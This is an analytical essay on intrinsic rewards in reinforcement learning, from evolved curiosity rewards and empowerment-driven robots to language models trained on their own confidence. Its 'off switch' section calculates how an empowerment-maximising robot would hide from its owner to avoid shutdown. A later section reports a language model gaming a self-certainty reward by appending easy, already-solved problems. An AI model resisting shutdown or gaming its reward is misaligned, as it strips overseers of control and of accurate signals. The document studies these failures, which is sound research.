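The largest effect came when Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent that could plan. It lived in a small grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them, which it could detect only by standing on it. Whenever it ate the worm, a new one appeared in one of the other corridors. The candidate rewards had the form

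$$r=\beta_F\,\phi_F+\beta_c\left(1-\frac{1}{c}\right)$$

where $\phi_F$ is 1 just after a meal and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. Repeating an action immediately earns nothing from the second term, while repeating it after ten steps earns 0.9 times $\beta_c$. The search chose 0.147 for $\beta_F$ and 0.989 for $\beta_c$, so it gave variety almost seven times the weight of food.

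Over 10,000 steps, agents with this reward ate 409 worms on average, compared with 61 for agents acting at random and about one for agents rewarded only for eating. The agents rewarded only for eating got stuck because their planner wrongly treated what they could sense as all the relevant information about their situation. It kept predicting food where they had found food before, and they had no other reward that would lead them to move on.

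### Why a limited learner gains from a different goal

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) attributes these results to the agent's limits. A reward that differs from the designer's goal can make up for an agent's short life, poor memory or wrong model. An agent that could foresee every consequence of its actions would need only the designer's goal as its reward.

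A test of this in the corridors let the agent see the worm but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. A worm could be up to eight steps away. With no planning, the agent acted at random whatever its reward. When it could plan eight or more steps ahead, the reward for eating was already optimal. At depths in between, the reward for variety helped a lot, in some cases at least as much as planning two more steps ahead.

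Other experiments gave the agent an inaccurate representation of its world. The Dark Room had two middle cells that the agent could not tell apart, and the Windy world had a fan that blew it away from the worm. The table converts the results to worms per 10,000 steps. The reference agent either kept track of where the worm might be or took the best route around the problem area.

| World | Random actions | Reward for food only | Best reward found | Reference agent |
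|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 60 | 0.1 | 745 | 1,153 |
| Dark Room | 44 | 138 | 895 | 903 |
| Windy | 18 | 335 | 806 | 826 |

In the Dark Room, the agent rewarded only for food kept entering the room and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted that it might come out on the other. The best reward found for this environment put a weight of −0.963 on the model's persistent errors, so the agent avoided places its model predicted poorly and walked around the room. Prediction-error curiosity gives errors a positive weight and would probably have sent the agent back into the room. Selecting rewards for fitness can therefore favour curiosity in one learner and nearly the opposite in another, depending on what each does badly.

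Sorg and colleagues conclude that designers should often give agents goals that differ from their own. This is sensible engineering advice, but it raises a safety concern, because the advantage of a different goal disappears as the agent gets better at planning. The researchers searched for a new reward at each planning depth, so they did not test what a strong planner does with a reward meant for a weak one. Such a planner would presumably pursue variety effectively and eat fewer worms than it could. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, make a similar point about people. They argue that someone who fully understood how the world works would leave more descendants by wanting as many as possible than by wanting food and sex.

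### A difference of degree

Singh and colleagues argue that intrinsic and extrinsic reward differ only in degree. Every reward signal arises inside the animal, so the two kinds can't be told apart by where the signal comes from. They propose ranking rewards by how directly the rewarded activity leads to reproductive success. Sex leads to it much more directly than childhood play does, but both only predict it.

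Their labels show how blurred the line between extrinsic and intrinsic reward is. In the 2009 paper, they call the reward for drinking extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes intrinsic, though neither activity adds fitness. Opening a box comes one step before a meal, while drinking happens in a different corner from the food, so by their ranking it's hard to see why the reward for drinking should count as less intrinsic. The labels seem to follow the ordinary view of thirst as a need and opening boxes as play.

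They do distinguish both kinds of reward from shaping rewards, which speed up learning without changing which policy is best, and whose influence fades as the agent learns. In the version with empty boxes, a shaping reward would have had to last 10,000 steps to be useful. An intrinsic reward in their sense is permanent and changes what the agent is trying to do.

### Learning the reward by gradient

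Trying every candidate is practical for a function with four or seven numbers, but not for one with thousands. Later methods instead work out which small change to the reward would raise fitness. If η is one number in the reward function and θ is a parameter of the agent's policy, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dF}{d\eta}=\frac{dF}{d\theta}\cdot\frac{d\theta}{d\eta}$$

with a sum over parameters when there are many. Suppose that raising the bonus for opening boxes by 0.01 makes the agent open them 2% more often, and each extra 1% brings three more meals. Raising the bonus by 0.01 then brings about six more meals, so the method raises it and measures again.

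Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, computed this kind of gradient from the agent's recorded experience. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, adjusted the reward during the agent's lifetime. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) defines the best intrinsic reward as the one that earns the agent the most extrinsic reward. The task score therefore plays the role of fitness, because the intrinsic reward is learned only for raising that score, even if nothing in it refers to the task.

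With these methods, the designer doesn't write the reward formula but still chooses the fitness measure and the form the reward can take. A designer can tell from the seven numbers in the box experiment that the reward favours opening boxes, but would find it much harder to identify a preference in a reward with thousands of parameters.

### Working backwards from the fruit fly

For living animals, evolution has already done this search, and researchers can try to infer what it produced. Kutscher and colleagues tried this for the fruit fly in an October 2026 study. Nine of the study's 20 rewards failed immediately because the simulated fly either never turned or turned only one way.

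The best match was DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), the method that rewards distinguishable habits. It resembles the option-learning method of Gregor and colleagues, except that the network predicts the habit at every step from the agent's current observation, and the agent also gets a bonus for varying its actions.

In real flies, activity in one brain region 8 to 15 seconds before a turn predicted its direction 66.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the fly's movements alone. For the DIAYN agent, the figures were 82.1% and 74.7%. The agent was more predictable than real flies, but in both, internal activity predicted turns about 1.1 times as accurately as movement did. The agent's habits also differed in how strongly they favoured left or right turns, and this spread resembled the differences between individual flies. Agents trained on other rewards varied much less.

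Kutscher and colleagues suggest that a small brain has room for only one fairly fixed way of exploring, so evolution spread different ways across the population. This resembles Sorg and colleagues' argument about limited learners, but it doesn't require any fly to compute a reward, because evolution could have fixed each fly's preference at birth. The study shows that a formula describes how flies differ, but not that the formula motivates them. The researchers also supplied the seven movements that the agents chose from, and the comparison covered only nine flies.

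### The parity argument

If a search of this kind gave people their curiosity, then an outside process determined what they find interesting, based on what aided reproduction. People still call their curiosity their own, so an engineer's choice of a machine's reward formula can't by itself show that the machine's curiosity belongs to somebody else. The philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada treats the two cases alike in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, saying that a reward function must be specified in advance, "either by the designer or by 'biology'".

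The argument assumes that people have something like a reward function. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, asks what, if anything, the reward function corresponds to in people. Even if the assumption holds, the argument only removes one reason for denying that a machine's curiosity is its own, and gives no reason for asserting it. A thermostat's target temperature also came from outside, and nobody concludes that the thermostat cares about the temperature, so something other than where their goals came from has to separate a person from a thermostat.

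Patrick Butlin, a philosopher who works on artificial agency, offers one such condition in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022). He argues that a system is an agent if it has learned to produce outputs because of what they lead to over a series of interactions. A program that learns Atari games from the score qualifies, since it comes to prefer moves that score nothing now but make later points possible. An image classifier doesn't qualify, because its answer about one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, and neither does a thermostat, because it doesn't learn.

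On this view, whether a system is an agent depends on its history as well as its behaviour. A network that learned to copy a game-playing agent from labelled examples would make the same moves without being an agent. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) goes further and suggests that systems which use a model to search ahead can act for reasons.

On this account, reinforcement learners have goals in the minimal sense that there are standards by which their actions succeed or fail. The account doesn't favour intrinsic reward, since an agent trained on game points has goals as fully as a curious one does. Butlin also says it doesn't describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. It can explain why the worm-hunting planner is an agent, but not whether worms or variety matter to it.

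### Three replies to the parity argument

Unlike evolution, an engineer builds a curious machine for a purpose, but it's hard to see how that purpose could make the curiosity less the machine's own. Suppose one engineer types in the numbers from the box experiment and another gets the same numbers from a blind search. The two agents would learn the same things in the same way, whatever the first engineer had in mind. Similarly, people deliberately bred collies to herd, yet the urge to herd still seems to be the collie's own.

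A better version of this reply is that an engineer can change an existing machine's reward function overnight, whereas evolution can't rewrite a living person's curiosity. That does make the machine's goals less secure, but the insecurity comes from the engineer's present power over the machine, and a person whose brain someone else could edit would be insecure in the same way.

A more serious difference is that animals have to keep themselves alive. None of Singh and colleagues' agents could die, so one with a terrible reward function still lived its full 10,000 steps and got a low fitness score. In nature, animals with bad reward functions die out, which is why Gershman expects evolution to weed out creatures that find everything blissful. *Re-biologizing RL* (2025) looks to evolution and the origin of life for the principled definition of agency that reinforcement learning lacks. Enactivists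 would say that an agent whose existence is not precarious has nothing to be concerned about.

In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin argues against a related claim, that only living, self-maintaining systems can have experiences that feel good or bad. Butlin's argument is that animals have such experiences about things outside themselves, such as reproduction, and that a non-living system could copy the internal processes behind them. What an experience is like depends on what happens inside the system. Reproduction is a good example of a goal that need not keep an animal alive, since Pacific salmon die after spawning. The claim about copying is weaker, because an enactivist would deny that the relevant processes can be copied in a system that doesn't need to maintain itself.

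People can reflect on what they want and revise it, but having goals of one's own doesn't require this ability. Babies explore long before they can examine their motives, and their curiosity is surely their own. Butlin likewise holds that reflecting on one's motives isn't essential to agency.

Sripada doubts that an agent can escape its original aims by revising its reward function. To learn a new reward function, the agent needs some standard for judging which one is better, and that standard is also fixed in advance. An agent whose highest aim is its own selfish interest could work out that deceiving people is wrong, but that conclusion would not motivate it. Sripada also argues that experience doesn't correct bad aims the way evidence corrects a bad initial belief, because a reward function corresponds to the rule that scores beliefs for accuracy, and evidence doesn't change that rule.

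Sripada infers that reinforcement learners can't be truly morally responsible for what they do. He calls it an open empirical question whether people are reinforcement learners, but infers that if they are, they can't be truly responsible either. This argument puts people and machines on a par by lowering the standing of people instead of raising that of machines. But a motivation can belong to an agent that isn't responsible for it, as a dog's curiosity is its own even though the dog isn't to blame for it.

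People seem to have more freedom here than the simulated agents, even on Sripada's account. In his example, a child with an inborn liking for time with his father and for displays of athleticism becomes devoted to the Detroit Lions, though neither liking is specific to football. For the agents in the grid, the value of opening a box stayed the same throughout. Sorg and colleagues' gradient method does change the reward during the agent's life, but the designer's goal determines the direction of every change.

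## Does an empowerment-driven robot have concerns of its own?

Enactivists hold that only a precarious agent, one that would fall apart without its own activity, can have concerns of its own. In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?* (2016), Guckelsberger and Salge argue that a machine could have such concerns if it were precarious and driven by empowerment, the measure of how much its actions can affect what it later senses. If the argument works, what such a robot seeks and avoids would matter to the robot itself, and it would also resist anyone who tried to switch it off.

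### Values that a designer adds

Guckelsberger and Salge start from a criticism of robotics by Froese and Ziemke, who asked in *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2009) how to build a system to which things matter from its own standpoint, and not only from that of its designer or an observer. Roboticists had given their machines bodies, sensors and feedback loops, and often a "value system", an internal signal that marks some outcomes as good. Froese and Ziemke accept that such a signal changes what a robot does, but they deny that it makes anything matter to the robot. One robot they discuss had two extra inputs that its designer labelled hunger and thirst. Both inputs shaped its behaviour, but each was a number that only the people watching took to mean a need.

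They make the same point with an imaginary robot that has to keep moving around a table without falling off. Suppose the experimenter adds a rule that it must also stay on one side of the table. A robot that crosses the middle now fails only by the experimenter's standard, because the new rule changes nothing for the robot itself.

Froese and Ziemke take their diagnosis from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who compared an animal with a target-seeking torpedo. Both sense, move and correct their errors. But the torpedo exists whether or not its mechanism is running, and a robot is likewise the same system whether it is on or off. For an organism, Jonas wrote, "to be going is its very existence". It has to keep rebuilding itself through its metabolism and can fail at any moment, which Jonas thought was the source of concern.

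### Constitutive autonomy and adaptivity

Froese and Ziemke turn this into two design principles. One is constitutive autonomy, which requires a system to generate its own identity. Such a system is a network of interdependent processes that together separate it from its surroundings. In a living cell, the metabolism makes the material of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the metabolism's chemicals from drifting away. If either fails, the other soon does too.

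Constitutive autonomy alone gives a very crude standard of good and bad, because an event either destroys the system or it doesn't, and a system that no longer exists can't be worse off. The second principle is therefore adaptivity, an idea from the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo. Events can be better or worse by degrees for an adaptive system, because it detects whether it is heading towards the limit of what it can survive and acts to turn back before it gets there. A bacterium that swims towards sugar before it starves is adaptive in this sense.

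Researchers have built robots that are adaptive without being autonomous. Di Paolo evolved simulated robots to approach lights while keeping the activity of their artificial neurons within a set range. He then swapped their left and right light sensors. The robots steered away from the lights and their neurons' activity left the range, which triggered changes in the neurons' connections until the activity returned to it. Some of the robots learned to approach lights again. But Di Paolo had chosen the range, and the activity could have returned to it without the robots finding another light.

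Constitutive autonomy is much harder to build. Froese and Ziemke think an agent with it can't be designed directly. They also rule out artificial evolution, because an evolutionary program has to start from individuals that somebody has already specified. The designer would instead have to create conditions in which an agent forms itself. Simulated cells come closest to this. In one model, a membrane that keeps breaking and repairing itself drifts towards higher concentrations of the particles it feeds on, although no rule specifies this movement. As of 2009, nobody had built a system that met both principles.

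### The argument from empowerment

Guckelsberger and Salge claim that empowerment can satisfy both. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A precarious agent has to get energy and materials from its surroundings, so it has to be able to act and to sense the results. Empowerment measures this ability.
2. At zero empowerment, nothing the agent does makes any difference to what it senses. It can't regain control by itself, and without outside help it will eventually fall apart. Zero empowerment therefore marks the limit of its viability.
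3. An agent that keeps its empowerment above zero preserves the ability it needs to go on doing so. This loop resembles the way a cell maintains itself, and it gives the agent constitutive autonomy.
4. Empowerment comes in degrees and depends on what could happen next. An agent crossing a narrow bridge in a strong wind has less of it near the edge, where a gust could end its ability to act. It can therefore tell safer situations from more dangerous ones, which makes it adaptive.
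5. If the agent's existence is precarious, the importance it gives to the edge of the bridge is grounded in keeping itself in existence. On Froese and Ziemke's principles, this importance amounts to "genuine concern".

The conclusion depends on precariousness, and Guckelsberger and Salge concede that empowerment doesn't create it. A designer has to build it in, or it has to arise from the agent's dependence on its environment. Empowerment gives a precarious agent a way to keep going.

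They prefer empowerment to a simpler measure such as a battery gauge because someone can switch off a robot whose battery is full, and switching it off always reduces its empowerment to zero. They also cite a 2014 simulation by Guckelsberger and Daniel Polani in which agents that maximised empowerment stayed alive when energy was very scarce. A designer using empowerment doesn't have to tell the agent which states count as death.

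### Is zero empowerment a kind of death?

Zero empowerment and death are less closely linked than the argument requires. A robot that powers down for a minute and restarts on a timer has no empowerment over the next ten seconds, but it will recover without help. Conversely, if a rover has enough charge for five kilometres and the only charger is ten kilometres away, it is certain to stop, but its empowerment over the next ten steps may be as high as ever.

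A longer horizon would correct both errors, but it takes far more computation, and a very long one can leave the agent with no preference between positions.

Having concerns also doesn't require much control. A conscious patient who is completely paralysed and on a ventilator can affect almost nothing and would die without help, but a great deal still matters to them. Guckelsberger and Salge's definition places this patient at or near the limit of viability, which is reasonable if the question is who can recover unaided.

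### A loop that makes nothing

Empowerment does maintain itself, but in a weaker sense than a cell, which produces its own parts. A robot that keeps its wheels out of the mud preserves its ability to avoid mud later, but it doesn't make the wheels, and they would still exist if it did nothing. The robot would produce itself only if its parts depended on its actions to exist, and empowerment can't make them do so.

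Guckelsberger and Salge admit that they haven't shown that their agent forms itself into a unit. They assume that something has already drawn the boundary between agent and world. Empowerment can't supply this boundary, because a designer can compute it for a whole robot, one of its arms, or a robot together with its charger, and can't tell from the results which of these is the agent.

The boundary of a self-maintaining system isn't always obvious. The robot EcoBot-II got its electricity from microbes that digested raw organic matter. Froese and Ziemke imagine a later version that could gather enough food to keep its microbes going. The microbes would then power the foraging that fed them. Froese and Ziemke suggest that the self-maintaining system would be this whole cycle, with the robot as only one part.

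### Who wrote the formula, and what is at risk

Froese and Ziemke wanted the designer to have no direct influence on the agent, but an engineer who installs empowerment as the reward has such influence. Guckelsberger and Salge concede that the reward doesn't truly emerge from the agent, but call it "sufficiently intrinsic". The engineer's role is a weak objection to the robot having concerns of its own, since people's motives came from evolution.

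Reversing the formula is a better test, and it supports Guckelsberger and Salge. The wheeled robot with the camera was no worse off when its reward was reversed, but a precarious robot is better off with the original formula, because one that sought low empowerment would soon destroy itself.

But the same is true of any reward that keeps a precarious robot going, including a crude reward for a full battery. The robot has something at stake because it is precarious, and empowerment measures how it is doing. That measure can also be wrong, so that the robot pursues options at the expense of its own upkeep. If its joints are wearing out and a repair means an hour without power, a robot with a horizon shorter than an hour can't distinguish the repair from death, and will avoid the one thing that would preserve it. It may also stay beside a dial because the dial has many positions, and neglect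 slow maintenance whose benefits lie beyond its horizon.

A robot that someone can switch back on also risks much less than an organism. Guckelsberger and Salge acknowledge that switching off a conventional robot is usually not a serious problem, since it doesn't have to repair itself continuously. They add, correctly, that a robot nobody ever restarts will eventually decay beyond recovery. But an agent is precarious only if its own activity holds off the decay. A parked car also decays, but driving it doesn't stop the rust, so the car isn't precarious in this sense.

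### Tracking viability and caring about it

Even if engineers solved all of this and built a robot that repaired itself, would fall apart if it stopped, and tracked its own viability accurately, it might still not care about anything. Froese and Ziemke present their two principles as necessary for having a standpoint and explicitly don't claim they are sufficient. Guckelsberger and Salge repeat this qualification in their conclusion. But the last step of their argument infers genuine concern from meeting the principles, which is valid only if the principles are sufficient.

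Froese and Ziemke also concede that the link between precariousness and meaning isn't logically necessary. They say readers should judge it by how coherent a theory it makes possible. So a sceptic can accept every fact about the self-repairing robot and still deny, without contradiction, that it cares whether it survives.

The argument does support the more modest conclusion that some events are good or bad for a precarious agent's continued existence, whatever its designer thinks, and that an agent driven by empowerment will often respond to those events appropriately. A program that learns Atari games has nothing comparable. But things can also be good or bad for a plant, and it responds to many of them, yet people disagree about whether anything matters to it.

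### Two uses of hunger

Oudeyer and Kaplan don't count hunger-like rewards as intrinsic, while enactivists trace an agent's own standards to bodily need. But Froese and Ziemke's example of the labelled inputs shows that a designer can't create a need just by adding a hunger signal. Empowerment appeals to Guckelsberger and Salge partly because it fits both views. It fits Oudeyer and Kaplan's because its formula doesn't depend on what the sensor readings mean, and it fits the enactivist view because it helps a precarious agent maintain itself.

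Other researchers tie reward directly to the state of the body. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin did this in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). They define a drive, D, as the distance between the body's present state, H, and its ideal state. The reward is the amount by which the drive falls:

$$r_t=D(H_t)-D(H_{t+1})$$

Suppose the ideal level of some nutrient is 10 and the animal is at 6. A meal worth 3 units brings it to 9, so the drive falls from 4 to 1 and the reward is 3. If the animal is already at 9, the same meal takes it to 12, so the drive rises from 1 to 2 and the reward is −1. Food is therefore rewarding only when the animal needs it.

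Adding up the discounted rewards gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t = D(H_0)-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D(H_{t+1})$$

The first term on the right is fixed, so an agent that maximises its reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the ideal over time. It can't gain reward overall by starving itself and then eating. Letting the level drop from 10 to 6 loses 4 units of reward, and restoring it one step later gains only 3.6 if γ is 0.9. This protects against self-manipulation better than Gershman's formula, under which an agent could gain reward by keeping its expectations low. But in a machine, a designer still has to choose the ideal levels, and a simulated agent that strays far from them may lose nothing except reward.

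In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose building the need into the robot's body, by making it from soft materials full of sensors so that it can be damaged and can detect the damage. They hope that a machine which regulates a vulnerable body could have something like feelings. A tear in the robot's skin would be damage whatever reward the engineer had written. But vulnerability is only part of precariousness, because a precarious system also has to hold itself together through its own activity, which a vase, for example, does not do.

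### An experiment with a limited energy store

The experiment that Belikov proposed in September 2026, to test whether intrinsic rewards can keep an agent fed, uses predators that hunt to refill their energy store. Their movements get weaker and noisier as it empties:

$$a_{\text{effective}}=m(e)\,a+\sigma(e)\,\varepsilon$$

Here a is the movement the agent chooses, e is its energy, ε is random noise, m is the strength of the movement and σ is the amount of noise. Belikov suggests setting m to e, with a lower limit, and σ to −ln(e/e_max), with an upper limit.

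We can estimate the effect on empowerment by treating the movement as a standard noisy channel. The table assumes a full store of 1, chosen movements with an average power of 1, sensors that add no noise, and energy levels at which neither limit applies.

| Energy | Strength of movement | Noise (standard deviation) | Empowerment per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 3.10 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.30 bits |
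| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.001 bits |

The agent has lost about 90% of its control when its energy store is half empty. If it has learned this, it should start hunting long before it runs out. Belikov plans to record the energy level at which it starts moving steadily towards prey, and how long it takes to recover from its lowest level. One comparison run would remove the effect of energy on movement. Another would replace the prey with food that stays still, because an agent might chase prey for reasons unrelated to energy. Other versions add a toy or a source of noise, to test whether the agent leaves them when its energy is low.

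Belikov has not yet reported results. Success would show that an agent can learn to feed itself without a reward for eating, but it would be much weaker evidence that the agent has concerns of its own. In the suggested equations, movement never falls below a minimum strength and noise never exceeds a maximum, so an agent with an empty energy store keeps a little control. Its empowerment therefore never reaches zero, which Guckelsberger and Salge consider the limit of viability. Measuring recovery from the lowest energy level, as planned, also requires the agent to survive there. A test of Guckelsberger and Salge's argument would need an empty store to end the agent permanently.

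### Habits in place of metabolism

Since nobody knows how to build a robot with a metabolism, some enactivists have looked for something else that an agent could work to sustain. In *The Problem of Meaning* (2022), Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese use habits. Drinking coffee every morning, for example, strengthens the bodily and environmental conditions that support the habit, and the habit fades if the person stops. They propose that a robot with self-sustaining habits would find a situation good or bad depending on whether the situation let those habits continue.

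Tying concern to habits rather than survival has the advantage that it can allow for people who care about music more than about their health. Some habits do nothing for an organism's survival, and some, such as smoking, harm it. But this is also a weaker requirement for having concerns. A stream deepens its bed by flowing through it, and the deeper bed keeps the stream in place, yet the stream has no concerns. Kiverstein and colleagues would answer that an agent must also be adaptive, which a stream isn't.

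Kiverstein and colleagues draw a similar distinction within active inference, the theory that agents act to bring about the observations they prefer. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam can fall into step, and the theory's mathematics describes this as each inferring the other's motion, but the pendulums can't do anything about their situation. Kiverstein and colleagues contrast them with a simulated bacterium, which they count as adaptive. It chooses between swimming straight on and tumbling into a new direction, weighing getting closer to food against learning more about its surroundings.

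Kiverstein and colleagues also raise a serious objection to their own example, but leave it for further research. A simulated bacterium might be a model of an autonomous agent without being one. It takes in no matter or energy, and it has no material body to maintain. The computer running it uses energy, but the bacterium's swimming does nothing to secure the supply. The same objection applies to the block-world agents and to Belikov's predators.

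A related objection, which they take from Tom Froese and Shigeru Taguchi, is that a deterministic simulation leaves no room for meaning to affect what an agent does, because the program's rules already fix every move. This objection seems too strong, because if the laws of physics turned out to be deterministic, it would also imply that meaning makes no difference to what people do.

Rafiee and Sutton think that intrinsic motivation makes an agent's standards only partly its own. In May 2026 they concluded that full autonomy in the enactive sense "remains unrealized". Froese and Ziemke had reached much the same conclusion 17 years earlier. Someone who rejects the enactive standard can accept this conclusion and still think that some machines have goals of their own.

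### The off switch

Guckelsberger and Salge conclude that a robot that maintains its empowerment would try to stop anyone from shutting it down, because a deactivated robot has zero empowerment. They use this to illustrate how zero empowerment works as a definition of death, and don't discuss it as a danger.

The robot on the grid shows how easily this behaviour could arise. Over one step, it has 2.32 bits of empowerment on open floor, 1.58 bits in a corner and none when it is off. Suppose its owner can reach the switch on open floor but not in the corner, and the robot moves to wherever its expected empowerment is highest. If the chance of being switched off in the open is p, its expected empowerment there is 2.32 × (1 − p) bits. Once p exceeds about 32%, this falls below 1.58 bits, so the robot goes to the corner and stays there. It needs no rule against obeying its owner, only a world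 model that includes the switch. The calculation is the same whether the person reaching for the switch is a thief or an engineer responding to an emergency.

A robot doesn't have to be precarious to behave like this. An ordinary robot that will restart undamaged tomorrow also has zero empowerment while it is off tonight, so it too will hide in the corner if it plans over a short horizon. A designer therefore can't dismiss the problem by showing that the robot has no real concerns.

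The designer of an ordinary robot could change the calculation, for example by giving the off state the same value as the open floor. The robot would then have no reason to avoid the switch, though if the open floor were its best option, it might also have no reason to avoid switching itself off. This change would defeat the purpose of a robot meant to have concerns of its own. Guckelsberger and Salge's argument relies on the robot treating the loss of all control as the thing to avoid, so removing that aversion would remove their grounds for saying that anything matters to it. And if the concern were genuine, switching the robot off might harm it, so its owner would have a moral reason to hesitate as well as a practical difficulty.

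The conflict may be less severe if a robot can have concerns other than staying active. On Kiverstein and colleagues' account, a robot might have the habit of returning to its dock every evening, where its owner switches it off for the night. Being switched off there would be part of the pattern the robot was trying to sustain, but it would presumably resist being switched off at noon.

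## Language models trained on their own confidence

A robot driven by empowerment has to sense what its actions do, but since 2025 researchers have also trained language models on a reward that needs no feedback from the outside world. Developers usually teach a model to reason by giving it problems with known answers. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and reinforcement learning makes the successful solutions more likely. This reward is extrinsic, and somebody has to supply the correct answers. The newer methods replace those answers with a score for the model's confidence.

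### Intuitor

The best-known method is Intuitor, which Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Intuitor's score, self-certainty, measures how far these probabilities are from an even spread, averaged over the whole answer:

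$$\text{self-certainty}(o\mid q)=-\frac{1}{|o|\,|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j=1}^{|V|}\ln\big(|V|\,p_{ij}\big)$$

Here q is the question, o is the answer, |o| is its length in tokens, |V| is the size of the vocabulary, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability of token j at position i. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a 50–50 split scores 0, a 90–10 split scores 0.51 and a 99–1 split scores 1.61. The score does not depend on which token is right.

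Training then works as follows:

1. The model writes seven answers to each problem.
2. The program computes the self-certainty of each answer.
3. It subtracts the average of the seven scores and divides by their standard deviation.
4. Reinforcement learning makes answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely, with a small penalty for drifting away from the original model.

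Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on 7,500 maths problems. The table gives the share of test problems it solved. MATH500 tests competition maths, and LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval test programming. In the majority-vote version, the most common of the seven answers counted as correct.

| Reward | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.544 | 0.093 | 0.236 |
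| Correct answers | 0.636 | 0.085 | 0.341 |
| Majority vote | 0.636 | 0.086 | 0.299 |
| Self-certainty | 0.612 | 0.153 | 0.416 |

Self-certainty achieved about three quarters of the improvement in maths without using any correct answers. It also did better on code, which the training data didn't include. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model becomes more confident when it explains its steps, so the reward favours explanation. Models they trained on code problems did start to reason in words before writing the program.

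They also found that the model could exploit the reward. When a frozen copy of the original model computed the scores, the model in training learned, after about 100 updates, to end its answer with a second problem that it had already solved. Its confidence in this easy problem raised the score, but its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the model in training scored itself, so that the scorer changed along with it. Zhao and colleagues concluded that self-scoring prevents reward hacking, but in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), self-certainty training collapsed after about 200 steps even on a model specialised in maths.

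### The reverse of curiosity

Intuitor's reward is nearly the opposite of curiosity, since it favours text that is predictable to the model. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the same point about their method, RENT, in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*. RENT rewards low entropy in the model's token probabilities, while exploration methods mostly encourage high entropy. Co-author Deepak Pathak had led the work on the Intrinsic Curiosity Module eight years earlier.

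Oudeyer and Kaplan's robot that preferred a blank wall had this kind of reward. A language model can similarly get a high reward by writing text that it can predict with near certainty.

Rewarding confidence can improve reasoning because models tend to be more confident when they are right. Prabhudesai and colleagues found this link was strongest in the last few tokens, where the model gives its answer. They also tested whether RENT merely teaches the model to format its answers as the grading program expects. Averaged over five benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.502 before training, 0.528 when they rewarded only correct formatting or assigned rewards at random, and 0.577 with RENT. So roughly a third of RENT's gain may have had nothing to do with confidence. Majority voting reached 0.559 and Intuitor 0.555.

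### Sharpening

A majority vote can't tell the model whether its favourite answer is right. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what repeated voting does to a single problem. Let p be the probability of the most common answer, and let β be the weight of the penalty for drifting away from the model as it was before the update. If the update reaches its optimum, the new probability is

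$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}$$

With β at 1, each update multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e, about 2.72. An answer that starts with a probability of 0.40 rises to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. The formula contains no term for correctness, so if that answer is wrong and the right one starts at 0.35, the right answer falls to 0.21, then 0.10, then 0.04.

The sharpening theorem extends this to the long run. If the most common answer never changes and every update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1 and the probability of every other answer approaches 0. Real updates go only part of the way to the optimum, so the process takes longer but ends at the same point. He et al. give a similar analysis for rewards based directly on confidence. The training helps if the model's initial preference was right and does harm otherwise.

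They checked this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. In 22 cases the model became more confident in its original answer, right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. In the two that improved, the model's default answer was wrong at first, but the most confident of its sampled answers was usually right.

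### Rise and fall

On large sets of problems, the early gains don't last. He et al. trained the same model on about 17,000 problems with five rewards: majority voting, self-certainty, two versions of entropy, and the total probability of the answer. Majority voting at first matched or beat training on correct answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The researchers varied the main training settings for each reward, and nearly every combination eventually got worse. With the most stable settings they could find, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

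The rewards failed in different ways. Total probability led to very short answers, because it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of ten tokens scores 0.35 and an answer of a hundred scores 0.00003. The entropy rewards avoid this by averaging over tokens, but the model learned to improve its average by repeating predictable text. Models trained on self-certainty or majority voting declined more slowly.

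In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), every confidence reward made answers to programming problems shorter and more repetitive. Within 100 training steps, answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, compared with about 5,300 for a model trained on checked results. The rate of repetition rose at least seventeenfold.

With settings chosen to speed up collapse, He and colleagues saw seven models collapse after 14 to 195 steps, depending on the model. The models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. The researchers propose using the time to collapse as a test, one that takes little compute, of which model is worth training. Most of these experiments used models with eight billion parameters or fewer, so the timing may be quite different for the much larger models that leading companies train.

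### How wrong votes can help

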